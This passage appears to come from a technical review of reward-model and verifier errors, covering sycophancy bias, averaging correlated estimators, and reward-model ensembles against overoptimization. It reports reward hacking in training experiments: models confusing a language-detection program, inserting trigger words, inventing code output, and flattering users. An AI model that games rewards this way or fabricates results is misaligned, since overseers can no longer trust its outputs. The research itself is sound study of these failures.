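Flattery is harder to measure, because agreeing with a user is often correct. Fein and colleagues therefore used only questions on which a reward model already scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models favoured agreement with the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases.

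Shapira and colleagues tested whether such a bias predicts what optimization will do. For each prompt containing a user's false belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. As n grew, best-of-n made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the others. Their formula for training with a KL penalty also shows that training has little to amplify if the original model almost never agrees with a false belief.

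A reward model's overall accuracy can hide these problems, because style and quality often go together. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, built a test from human comparisons in which style and quality conflict. Five reward models agreed with the human choice on 20% to 51% of the pairs, and four did worse than chance. These figures don't describe ordinary use, where most pairs involve no such conflict, but optimizing against a reward model favors responses that score well for their style rather than their quality.

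OpenAI found a bias of this kind in a deployed product. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured metaphors about mythical creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. The habit also spread to other personalities through a feedback loop in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and employees noticed that it mentioned goblins too.

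### Correcting one feature at a time

A bias that depends on a known feature is in principle easy to correct. Fein and colleagues found a direction in a reward model's activations that separates long answers from short ones, and removed it before the model computed its score. In a best-of-64 test, this cut the average correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. The method also reduced the penalty for uncertainty, with little effect on general accuracy. It did not work for flattery, because removing agreement with wrong suggestions also removed agreement with correct ones.

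Liu and colleagues edit only the final layer of the reward model. They choose which features to correct by checking which ones influence the scores on a new dataset. On the pairs where style and human choice conflict, their edits raised average accuracy from 33% to 51%. Language models trained with one of the edited reward models were less wordy and flattered users less, and a separate language-model judge rated their quality about the same.

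Correcting one bias can increase the influence of another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with a reward model and subtracted points for every 100 tokens (word pieces) in a response. The responses became shorter, but the language model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

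In terms of the linear model, the correction set one δ near zero and left the others unchanged. The optimizer then gained most by increasing a different overvalued feature. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish this outcome from a successful correction, even if the testers know the true quality of every response. The difference appears only in what the language model writes after optimization. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to rule out such a shift.

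### Random and systematic errors in training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards allows a cleaner comparison of random and systematic errors. A program called a verifier checks each response, for instance against an answer key or by running code on tests, and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers can start with an accurate verifier, add errors of a chosen kind and measure true performance throughout training. These errors can be false positives, which reward wrong responses, or false negatives, which reject correct ones.

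Most of these experiments use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that generates several responses to a prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, explains why GRPO tolerates random errors. If the false-positive rate is F and the false-negative rate is G, wrong responses earn F on average and correct ones earn 1 − G. Subtracting the group average removes F, just as ranking removes an offset, and leaves the gap between correct and wrong responses, J = 1 − F − G. As long as J is positive, training still pushes in the right direction, but more weakly.

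*Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this prediction by randomly flipping rewards while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code. Gupta and Joshi report that the model learned at positive J, made no progress at J = 0 and got worse at negative J. But at J = 0.3, it solved only 14.6% to 16.0% of the test problems on its first attempt, depending on the mix of errors, compared with 20.8% with accurate rewards. False positives hurt performance more than false negatives did.

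Random errors can harm training, and the amount of harm depends on how the errors are arranged. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short programming problems. In some runs, they occasionally reversed the rewards for a whole group of responses to one prompt. Reversing 20% of the groups lowered the final score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. A reversed group pushes training in the opposite direction, so reversing a share p of the groups leaves 1 − 2p of the original push on average. Reversing the rewards for individual responses did more harm: at a rate of 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups. With 90 validation problems and only a few runs per setting, the small differences are uncertain.

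Random labels can also remove nearly all the signal. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests replacing the correct answers to mathematics problems with random numbers. Hardly any response matches a random number, so the rewards carry almost no information about correctness, J is near zero and performance collapses. Using a language model's wrong answers as the key did less damage, but Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of those supposedly wrong answers were right.

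*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of random and systematic errors. They trained two language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task on which accurate rewards raised success from about 20% to 90%. Random false positives and false negatives slowed training but had little effect on the final result. Systematic false negatives had much the same effect. When the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to confuse the program that detected the language. Both then improved at arithmetic because the remaining rewards still went to correct answers.

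Systematic false positives were far more harmful, and the result depended on the feature that triggered them. In one run the verifier accepted any response containing "Certainly", and in another any response containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report success rates of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with accurate rewards. "Certainly" fits at the start of a normal solution, so the model inserted it and kept calculating, although the reward then provided little pressure to improve further. With "python", the model wrote code that it couldn't run and then made up the output.

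To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured how far the average true reward of responses containing the trigger was above or below the overall average, which they call conditional advantage. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases associated with poor responses led to collapse, while those associated with good responses led to a plateau. Rare phrases associated with poor responses usually died out before training could amplify them. The KL calculation above assumed that the overvalued feature is unrelated to quality, but in these experiments the relation between the two largely determined whether training plateaued or collapsed.

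The initial error rate predicted the final result poorly. In another test, the verifier accepted any answer within a set distance of the correct one, and training stalled below the normal level. Egashira and colleagues then accepted only answers that were too high, or only those that were too low. This halved the range of accepted errors but made the final result worse, because the rewards steadily pushed the model in one direction.

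In the milder cases, using the accurate verifier at one step in ten undid most of the plateau. Preventing collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

The triggers in these experiments were artificial, but ordinary verifiers fail in similar ways. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to accept responses beginning with a phrase such as "Thought Process:". After training with this judge, 94% of a model's outputs consisted of that phrase. In a study with a different judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty responses. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly reports an experiment in which the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell.

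Training cannot always exploit a lasting error. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines programming problems whose tests miss some mistakes, and finds that close to half of the extra reward goes to wrong code. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that these gaps raised the training reward by 8.37 points and left accuracy on separate problems almost unchanged. A gap in one problem's tests rewards a mistake on that problem only, so, unlike a word such as "python", it gives the model no habit that earns reward everywhere.

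## Averaging several estimators and the floor it reaches

Averaging several estimators reduces the errors specific to each one but leaves unchanged the errors they share about each option. The error of the average therefore has a floor, however many estimators are added. So does the amount by which the average overstates the value of the option it ranks highest.

### The variance of an average

Offsets aside, the average of M estimators' errors on option i is a_i plus the average of M independent private errors, so its variance is σ_a² + σ_c²/M. If σ² is the total variance of one estimator's error, then σ_a² is ρ_e × σ², where ρ_e is the correlation between two estimators' errors on the same option. This gives

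variance of the average error = σ² × (ρ_e + (1 − ρ_e)/M)

The formula holds for any errors with equal variances, whatever causes the correlation. The variance of the sum of M errors is the total of M variances, each equal to σ², and M(M − 1) covariances, which average ρ_e × σ². Dividing this total by M² gives the formula. If the correlation differs between pairs of estimators, ρ_e is the average over all pairs.

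Independent estimators would have an average error with variance σ²/M. Comparing the two expressions shows how many independent estimators the correlated group is worth:

effective number of estimators = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ_e)

As M grows, this number approaches 1/ρ_e and never exceeds it.

| Estimators M | ρ_e = 0 | ρ_e = 0.1 | ρ_e = 0.3 | ρ_e = 0.5 | ρ_e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.82 | 1.54 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
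| 5 | 5 | 3.57 | 2.27 | 1.67 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.26 | 2.70 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.17 | 3.26 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| Ceiling | None | 10 | 3.33 | 2 | 1.11 |

Averaging five estimators removes 80% of the private variance and averaging ten removes 90%, whatever the correlation, so adding more helps little. In the running example, where ρ_e is 0.5, averaging a hundred estimators reduces the total error variance less than averaging two independent ones.

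Averaging can reduce error more when the errors oppose one another than when they are independent. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), which models how errors pass through panels and selection stages, gives the example of a language-model judge that compares two responses and favors the one in a particular position. Developers run the judge twice, swapping the order the second time, so the position error changes sign and cancels in the average. A preference for longer answers has the same sign in both runs, so it remains.

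### Results from research on human experts

Researchers first worked out this limit for human experts. Hogarth (1978) asked how many experts a decision maker should consult when their opinions are correlated. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, asked how many independent sources a group of dependent ones is equivalent to, and found that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low". This was surprising enough that Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, tried to explain intuitively why one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

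Hogarth's formula concerns validity, the correlation between estimates and the truth. If each expert has validity v and any two experts' estimates have a correlation of r, the average of M experts has validity

v × √(M / (1 + (M − 1)r))

Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, note that this is essentially Clemen and Winkler's result, because the expression under the square root is the effective number of experts. But r is the correlation between the estimates, whereas ρ_e is the correlation between their errors. Good experts agree partly because they are all close to the truth. If each has a validity of 0.7 and their errors are independent, their estimates have a correlation of 0.49, and the validity of the average approaches 0.7/√0.49, which is 1. If the estimates instead have a correlation of 0.8, the limit is 0.78. Agreement lowers the limit below 1 only when the experts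 agree more than their accuracy explains.

In one study that Broomell and Budescu describe, thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast the number of pages it would sell in a year. They all used the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. If each forecaster had a validity (correlation with the true value) of 0.6, the validity of their average would stay below 0.78 however many such forecasters were added. If each had a validity of 0.77, the square root of 0.60, the average could approach perfect validity as the group grew.

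Broomell and Budescu model each opinion as a weighted average of cues, such as medical tests or past sales, plus random noise. In their model, how alike the opinions are depends heavily on the correlation between the cues. If the cues have a correlation of 0.8, two experts who rely on entirely different cues and make no random errors still have opinions with a correlation of 0.8. Choosing experts who think differently may therefore do little to make their opinions less alike when the available cues are highly correlated.

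Averaging two guesses from one person improves accuracy less than averaging guesses from two people. In an experiment by Vul and Pashler that Arbuzov cites, 428 people each guessed the answers to questions and then guessed again. Averaging a person's two guesses was as accurate as averaging the guesses of 1.11 different people. When the second guess came three weeks later, the figure rose to 1.32.

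A less accurate estimator can be a better addition to a group than a more accurate one if its errors are less correlated with the others'. Suppose type A estimators have an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with each other, while type B estimators have a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.1. The average of three type A estimators has an error variance of 0.67, compared with 0.80 for three of type B. With twenty estimators, type B does better, at 0.29 compared with 0.53 for type A. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* (Lamberson and Page, 2012) proves more generally that when a group mixes types, the most accurate type should be in the majority if the group is small, but the type with the least covariance among its own members should dominate if the group is large.

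### The winner's overstatement

If all N options are equally good and the errors are normal, averaging M estimators and picking the highest average gives

overstatement = m_N × √(σ_a² + σ_c²/M)

As M grows, this falls toward m_N × σ_a. The table applies the formula to the running example, with ten options and σ_a² = σ_c² = 0.5.

| Estimators M | Overstatement | Part due to shared errors | Part due to private errors |
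|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.14 | 1.04 | 0.10 |
| No limit | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0 |

Five estimators with independent errors would reduce the overstatement to 0.69. Here, no number of estimators brings it below 1.09.

Averaging more estimators reduces the total overstatement of the selected option's value but increases the part due to shared errors. With one estimator, private errors often push another option ahead of the one that all the estimators overrate. Averaging cancels out these private errors, so the option with the largest shared error is selected more often.

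More options also raise the floor. With 100 options it is 1.77, so picking the best of 100 options using the average of an unlimited number of estimators overstates the winner's value more than picking the best of ten using a single estimator.

Averaging still leads to better choices when the options differ. Suppose the true values of the ten options are also normal, with a standard deviation of 1, so the best of them is worth 1.54 on average. The option chosen using one estimator is worth 1.09 on average, compared with 1.22 using the average of five and 1.26 using the average of an unlimited number. Regret, the shortfall from the best option, therefore falls from 0.45 to 0.32 and then to 0.28. Five estimators with independent errors would reduce it to 0.13, and adding more would bring it toward zero.

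### A leaderboard with a jury of judges

Arbuzov applies the same formula to a leaderboard that ranks 20 equally good language models by their average score from a jury of language-model judges. Each judge has a lasting bias for or against each model, perhaps because of the model's style. These biases have a standard deviation of 0.5, and each judgment also contains fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1. The scores are in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success.

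One judge overstates the winner's value by 2.09. Averaging ten judges reduces this to 0.66 if their biases are uncorrelated, but only to 1.07 if the biases have a correlation of 0.9. At that correlation, adding more judges cannot reduce the overstatement below 0.89. Arbuzov chose these parameters for illustration and has not estimated them from a real jury.

The correlation of 0.9 applies only to the biases. Most of a judge's error is noise, so the total errors of two judges have a correlation of 0.18. That correlation still limits the jury to the equivalent of 5.6 independent judges, although it could make the judges look nearly independent. The overstatement depends on the square root of the correlation, so its floor is 42% of a single judge's overstatement.

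Ten judges this similar are also barely better than one judge scoring every model ten times. Repeating the judgment averages out the noise but leaves the judge's bias. By the same formula, the overstatement is 1.10 for the single judge, compared with 1.07 for the jury.

The floor depends on the size of the judges' biases as well as their correlation. Replacing the jury with judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.3 would lower the floor from 0.89 to 0.51 if the new biases were no larger, but raise it to 1.02 if they were twice as large. Judges from another model family therefore help only if their biases are less correlated and not much larger.

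### A limit that does not require normal errors

The limits that Afrin and Shihab prove, √(2v ln N) for the overstatement (offsets aside) and twice that for the regret, do not require normal errors. The errors need only be sub-Gaussian. For the averaged error, this means that for every number t,

average of exp(t × error) ≤ exp(t² × v/2)

Extreme errors are then about as rare as under a normal distribution with variance v. The proof resembles the one for the upper bound on m_N. It sums one term for each option, so the errors on different options need not be independent.

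For five estimators in the running example, v is 0.6, the limit on the overstatement is 1.66, and the actual overstatement is 1.19. Under a related limit for single decisions, the winner's estimate is too high by no more than 2.52 with 95% probability.

These limits are tight only in a narrow sense. If the averaged errors are independent and normal, the ratio of the largest of N errors to √(2v ln N) approaches 1 as N grows. Afrin and Shihab do not show that the overstatement or regret comes close to its limit when the options differ in quality. They simulated 120 combinations of the number of estimators, the number of options and the correlation, with 50,000 prompts for each. The largest error reached at most 79% of its limit, the overstatement 56% and the regret 12%. The limit on regret is therefore useful as a worst-case guarantee but not as an estimate of typical regret.

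The guarantee also depends on assumptions that are hard to check. Extreme errors must be rare, and measuring the variance of the errors doesn't show this, since a modest sample may contain no extreme errors. The errors must also average zero across the options the source produces. The limits still hold when a search proposes new options in response to earlier scores, provided the error on each new option averages zero given all earlier options and scores. A search that proposes longer answers because long ones have scored well violates this condition.

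### When more estimators do lead to the right answer

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a more encouraging result about training with a KL penalty. They average the scores of n reward models drawn independently from some distribution, such as repeated training runs with different random seeds. As n grows, the true reward of a language model trained optimally on this average converges, at a rate of 1/√n, to the true reward it would reach if trained on the mean of the whole distribution. If that mean equals the true reward for every response, training on the ensemble approaches the result of training on a perfect reward model.

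The condition in the last sentence requires the error on each response to average zero over all the reward models that the process could produce. In the notation used here, this means that every shared option error a_i is zero. The overstatement is then m_N × σ_c/√M, which also falls at the rate 1/√M and has no floor.

Estimates can be unbiased in Smith and Winkler's sense and still share an error that averaging does not remove. In the running example, the shared errors average zero over many options, so the estimates are unbiased in that sense. But for any particular option, a_i stays the same as more estimators are added, and the average converges to the true value plus a_i. Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach the same conclusion for reward models with a systematic bias. Training still converges, but to the result of training on the biased mean.

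Even without shared errors, a small ensemble may not be good enough despite the 1/√n rate, because the constant in the bound can be very large. The proof bounds the difference in true reward by this constant times the typical difference between the two reward functions. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the constant is at most exp(2/λ)/λ, where λ is the penalty strength. This is about 7 at λ = 1 and nearly five billion at λ = 0.1. Actual losses may be far smaller than these worst cases, but the theorem guarantees little for five reward models under a weak penalty.

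### Median, minimum and penalized averages

Developers also combine scores in more cautious ways. They can take the median, so that a minority of extreme scores has little influence, or the minimum, so that an option needs a high score from every estimator. They can also subtract the standard deviation of the scores from their mean, which penalizes options the estimators disagree on.

None of these rules removes a shared error. Suppose every estimator's score for an option rises by the same amount t. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the median and the minimum both rise by t. The mean rises by t too, while the standard deviation stays the same because the distances between the scores do. For all these rules,

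rule(s_1 + t, …, s_M + t) = rule(s_1, …, s_M) + t

Estimator j's score for option i is the true value v_i plus a_i + b_j + c_ij. Taking t to be v_i + a_i gives

combined score = v_i + a_i + rule(b_1 + c_i1, …, b_M + c_iM)

Averaging leaves the shared error a_i unchanged, just as it does the true value. The last term contains only offsets and private errors, so it cannot correct for a_i. If the options are equally good, the combined score of the option with the largest shared error is on average m_N × σ_a higher than a typical option's. The winner scores at least as high, so its average lead over a typical option cannot fall below that floor.

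The cautious rules can still report a lower value for the winner because they lower every option's score. The table shows approximate results for five estimators in the running example.

| Rule | Average change to every score | Winner's lead over the average option | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Median | 0 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −0.66 | 1.25 | 0.58 |
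| Minimum | −0.82 | 1.30 | 0.47 |

The minimum has the smallest overstatement, but only because it lowers the estimates overall, much as subtracting a constant would. The winner's lead, which is due entirely to luck here, is largest under the minimum. When private errors are normal and equally large, the mean averages them out most effectively, so the other rules produce noisier rankings.

Cautious rules are more useful when private errors are occasionally very large. Suppose one of five estimators has a flaw that adds ten points to a worthless answer, and the other four correctly score it zero. The mean is two points. The median and the minimum are zero, and the mean minus one standard deviation is about −2.5, so the penalty more than cancels the error. If all five estimators have the flaw, each of these rules gives ten points.

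Between these extremes, only some of the estimators share an error. The minimum still works if four of the five have the flaw, whereas the median fails once three do. But with the minimum, one estimator that scores too low can cause a good option to be rejected. If a single estimator scores the best answer ten points too low, the minimum falls by ten points, the mean falls by two, and the median barely changes. The best rule therefore depends on whether large errors usually raise an option's score, as they tend to when an optimizer is searching for high scores.

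In a small test by Afrin and Shihab, the rule for combining scores made little difference. Five reward models scored 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The minimum and a penalized average each picked a correct answer to 13 problems, and the mean did so for 12. There was at least one correct answer among the 32 for 44 of the problems. The language model that wrote the answers was weak, so the test could not have detected a modest advantage for one rule over another.

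A weighted average also keeps the full shared error if the weights add up to one, but the weights can cancel an error that affects the estimators to different degrees. If a long answer gains one point from the first estimator and two from the second, doubling the first score and subtracting the second removes the length bias and keeps the true value. The result has five times the private variance of a single score, and choosing the weights requires knowing how strongly length affects each estimator. The scores alone can't show this, because they would look the same if long answers were better and the estimators differed only in how much they raised the score for it.

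## Experiments with reward-model ensembles

Averaging cannot reduce the overstatement below the level set by the errors the estimators share. Developers of reward models can influence how much error is shared, because they choose how the members of an ensemble differ. The members may differ only in the order in which they saw the training data, or they may differ from pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of general text) onward. In most experiments, ensembles outperform single reward models, and they do better when their members were pretrained separately. But some biases appear in every member, so the ensemble has them too.

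### Twenty-five reward models per task

Most later work refers to the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of text used to train each copy. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models of each size.

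The experiments used three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without contradicting them. The reward models learned from human comparisons for the first two tasks, and from examples labelled by whether one text follows from another for the third.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on test data similar to the training data. The 3-billion-parameter models agreed with the human choice on 71.4% of the Reddit pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed more when each one picked the best of 64 summaries and the others scored its pick. The table compares the pick with an average summary.

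| Size of the reward models | Gain in the picking model's own score | Gain according to models from the same pretraining run | Gain according to models from other pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.39 | 94% of it | 80% of it |
| 770 million | 2.12 | 92% of it | 74% of it |
| 3 billion | 2.21 | 89% of it | 76% of it |

If the scores are roughly normal and equally spread, these percentages are also the correlations between two models' scores for the same prompt. For the largest models, about 11% of the variance in the scores is then specific to one reward model, and another 13% is shared by models from the same pretraining run. The remaining 76% is shared by all 25 models and reflects both true quality and the errors they all make.

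How much averaging removes therefore depends on whether the models share a pretraining run. Averaging five models removes four fifths of the 11%, or about 9 points, if they come from one run, and four fifths of the whole 24%, or about 19 points, if they come from separate runs.

### Results for best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. In a pretraining ensemble, each member comes from a different pretraining run, while in a fine-tuning ensemble, all five come from the same run. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a larger T5 reward model, used as the evaluator, scored the selected response above one from the original language model. The results below are for ensembles that take the mean score, with 64 responses per prompt for the summaries and 32 for the assistant.

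| Task and size of the reward models | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

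The order is the same in every row. In the third row, the pretraining ensemble lost to the original model on 10.0% of prompts, while the single model lost to it on 14.7%, so the ensemble removed about a third of the losses. On the Reddit summaries, a single larger reward model with 3 billion parameters did about as well as five models of 770 million parameters, which have more parameters in total. On the assistant task, the five smaller models did slightly better.

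The rule for combining the scores mattered little. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and cautious rules such as the minimum did slightly better only with the smaller models on the Reddit summaries.

Reinforcement learning exploits the reward models' errors more than best-of-n does. The next table gives the evaluator's average score on the assistant task after training with the smallest reward models at several strengths of the KL penalty.

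| Penalty strength λ | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Under a strong penalty, the single reward model, the fine-tuning ensemble and the pretraining ensemble performed about equally, because the language model couldn't change enough to exploit errors in any of them. As the penalty weakened, the single model failed first, then the fine-tuning ensemble. The pretraining ensemble lasted longest, but its score also dropped when λ was lowered from 0.05 to 0.025. On the Reddit summaries, even the pretraining ensemble of the smallest models produced worse results at the weakest penalty than at moderate ones. Eisenstein and colleagues saw no such decline for pretraining ensembles of larger models.

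The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, so it may share some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not seen this data, to compare the responses. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles' results above those of single models. In best-of-n, it rated pretraining ensembles clearly above fine-tuning ensembles on the Reddit summaries, but the difference on the assistant task was not statistically significant. During reinforcement learning, quality declined more by PaLM 2's ratings than by the T5 evaluator's. An evaluator with the same training data as the reward models can therefore make an ensemble look safer than it is.

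### Biases that every member had

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the outputs before and after reinforcement learning and picked out five large changes that the ensemble had not prevented. All five came from training with 770-million-parameter reward models in the more diverse kind of ensemble, whose members were pretrained separately.

On the assistant task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were formatted as lists, and the share was the same among preferred and rejected responses. After training, about 50% of the language model's outputs were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members used alone.

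Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, even though the preferred summaries in the preference data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. The longest passage that a summary copied from the post also doubled in length, though the preference for copying in the data was also slight.

The news summaries changed in the opposite direction. Their reward models scored only whether a summary was consistent with the article, and the language model learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer chances for error. Ensembles brought only small gains, and the two kinds of ensemble did about equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every reward model could be exploited by the same simple strategy.

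They found these five changes by looking for them, so the examples don't indicate how common shared biases are. Not every change is wholly an error, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people often like lists. But the preference data didn't justify a sixfold increase in lists, and it contained few summaries as long as those the trained model wrote.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain these shared errors by how reward models behave far from their training data. Members of an ensemble tend to disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad, where small differences in training change the rating. Far from the data, they may all extend the same trend, so their scores agree even though no training data supports them. Reinforcement learning moves the language model's outputs toward such regions because the scores there are high.

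A simple calculation shows why a penalty for disagreement may not help. Suppose each member overvalues every extra word by a slightly different amount, with a mean of δ and a standard deviation of s. For a response with φ extra words, the members' errors have a mean of δ × φ and a standard deviation of s × φ. If the combined score is the mean minus k standard deviations, the response is overvalued by

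(δ − k × s) × φ

Disagreement and the shared error both grow with length. If δ is 0.010 and s is 0.002, a response with 100 extra words gains 1.0 point in the mean and 0.8 after subtracting one standard deviation. Removing the incentive to add words would require a penalty of five standard deviations, which would also reject many good responses that the members disagree on.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer their theorem on large ensembles as an explanation of these results.

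### Ensembles tested against a gold reward model

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), published two months earlier, had reached a more favourable conclusion. The researchers replaced human judgment with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters, which chose the better of two responses to each of 46,000 prompts. They then trained smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on those choices. Because the gold model can score any response, they could follow the "true" reward throughout optimization. In some experiments they also reversed 25% of the choices at random to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

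The five members of each ensemble shared the same pretrained model and training data and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. The researchers compared the mean of the members' scores with the minimum and with the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They tested best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, compared with the 64 that Eisenstein and colleagues used.

With 44-million-parameter reward models and accurate labels, all three rules raised the final gold score by about 30% compared with a single model. With noisy labels, the improvement reached about 75%. The cautious rules showed no overoptimization in best-of-n, meaning the gold score never declined as n increased. With the mean, the score declined when the labels were noisy.

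In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without visibly reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced the final gold score considerably. With the small penalty, the ensembles' results remained stable when the researchers extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

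Disagreement between the ensemble members helps explain why the cautious rules worked. With noisy labels, the variance between the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained on the penalized score. The model trained on the mean was finding responses that some members overrated and others did not. Cautious rules handle these large errors well because the members don't share them. Searching 12,500 responses is also more likely to turn up such errors than searching 64.

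The benefit levelled off quickly as the ensemble grew. Four members did noticeably better than three, but a fifth usually added little.

The two studies disagree partly because they define error differently. In the design with a gold model, the gold model's biases are correct by definition. If it overvalues long answers, the small reward models trained on its choices learn to do the same, and a longer answer then raises the measured quality. A bias like the ones Eisenstein and colleagues found could therefore go unnoticed. Reversing choices at random doesn't reproduce such a bias, because the reversals favour no particular feature, whereas human annotators may consistently favour one.

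Coste and colleagues published sample answers that hint at what a gold score can miss. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the language model trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The one trained with the variance penalty repeated itself less, but it placed the airport 70 miles east of the city. This is only one example, but it shows that an answer can avoid the obvious signs of overoptimization and still be wrong.

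The studies also measured reinforcement learning differently. Coste and colleagues recorded the gold score and the KL divergence at successive points of one training run. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate model at each penalty strength for a fixed number of steps, enough for training to roughly converge. They argue that a model partway through a run may not yet have the highest reward possible at its current KL divergence from the original model. They describe their results with human preference data as less favorable to ensembles than those of Coste and colleagues.

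### Ensembles built from one pretrained model

The idea that a shared pretrained model limits an ensemble came from a negative result. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, wanted to save human labour by asking annotators only about the pairs of summaries that an ensemble was unsure of. All members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained model, but each had a newly initialized final layer and was trained on a random half of the comparisons.

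The method repeatedly drew 16 pairs at random and chose the one on which the ensemble members disagreed most, until it had 4,096 labelled pairs. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs. In earlier work by Christiano and colleagues on simulated robots and Atari games, a similar method had helped in about three quarters of the tasks.

Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. They measured how well disagreement among an ensemble's members predicted the ensemble's errors. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so even the largest ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Giving the members different halves of the data made no statistically significant difference.

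Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because all of them had started from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning a pretrained model greatly reduces the labelled data needed, but only if the fine-tuned model stays close to the pretrained one, so members with the same starting point also stay close to one another. They proposed pretraining several smaller models instead, which Eisenstein and colleagues later did.

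The weak correlation Gleave and Irving found between disagreement and error seems at odds with the success of the variance penalty in the gold-model experiments, where the members also shared a pretrained model. But Gleave and Irving measured disagreement on ordinary summaries, while the gold-model experiments applied the penalty to responses that an optimizer had pushed to high scores. Disagreement may predict ordinary errors poorly but still identify the extreme cases that only one or two members overrate.

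In a related use of disagreement, Afrin and Shihab trained one language model on prompts where their judges disagreed and another on random prompts. Over three training runs, a separate judge scored the first model 0.023 higher on average. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069, so the pilot does not establish whether the method helps.

Ensembles can work very well when their members have no common starting point. McKinney and colleagues also tested a five-member ensemble with their simulated agents, which had to stay in one of two rooms. With the ensemble, every new agent did at least as well as the original agents, whereas some had done much worse with a single learned reward function. The original agents, which had collected the training data, did no better with the ensemble than without it.

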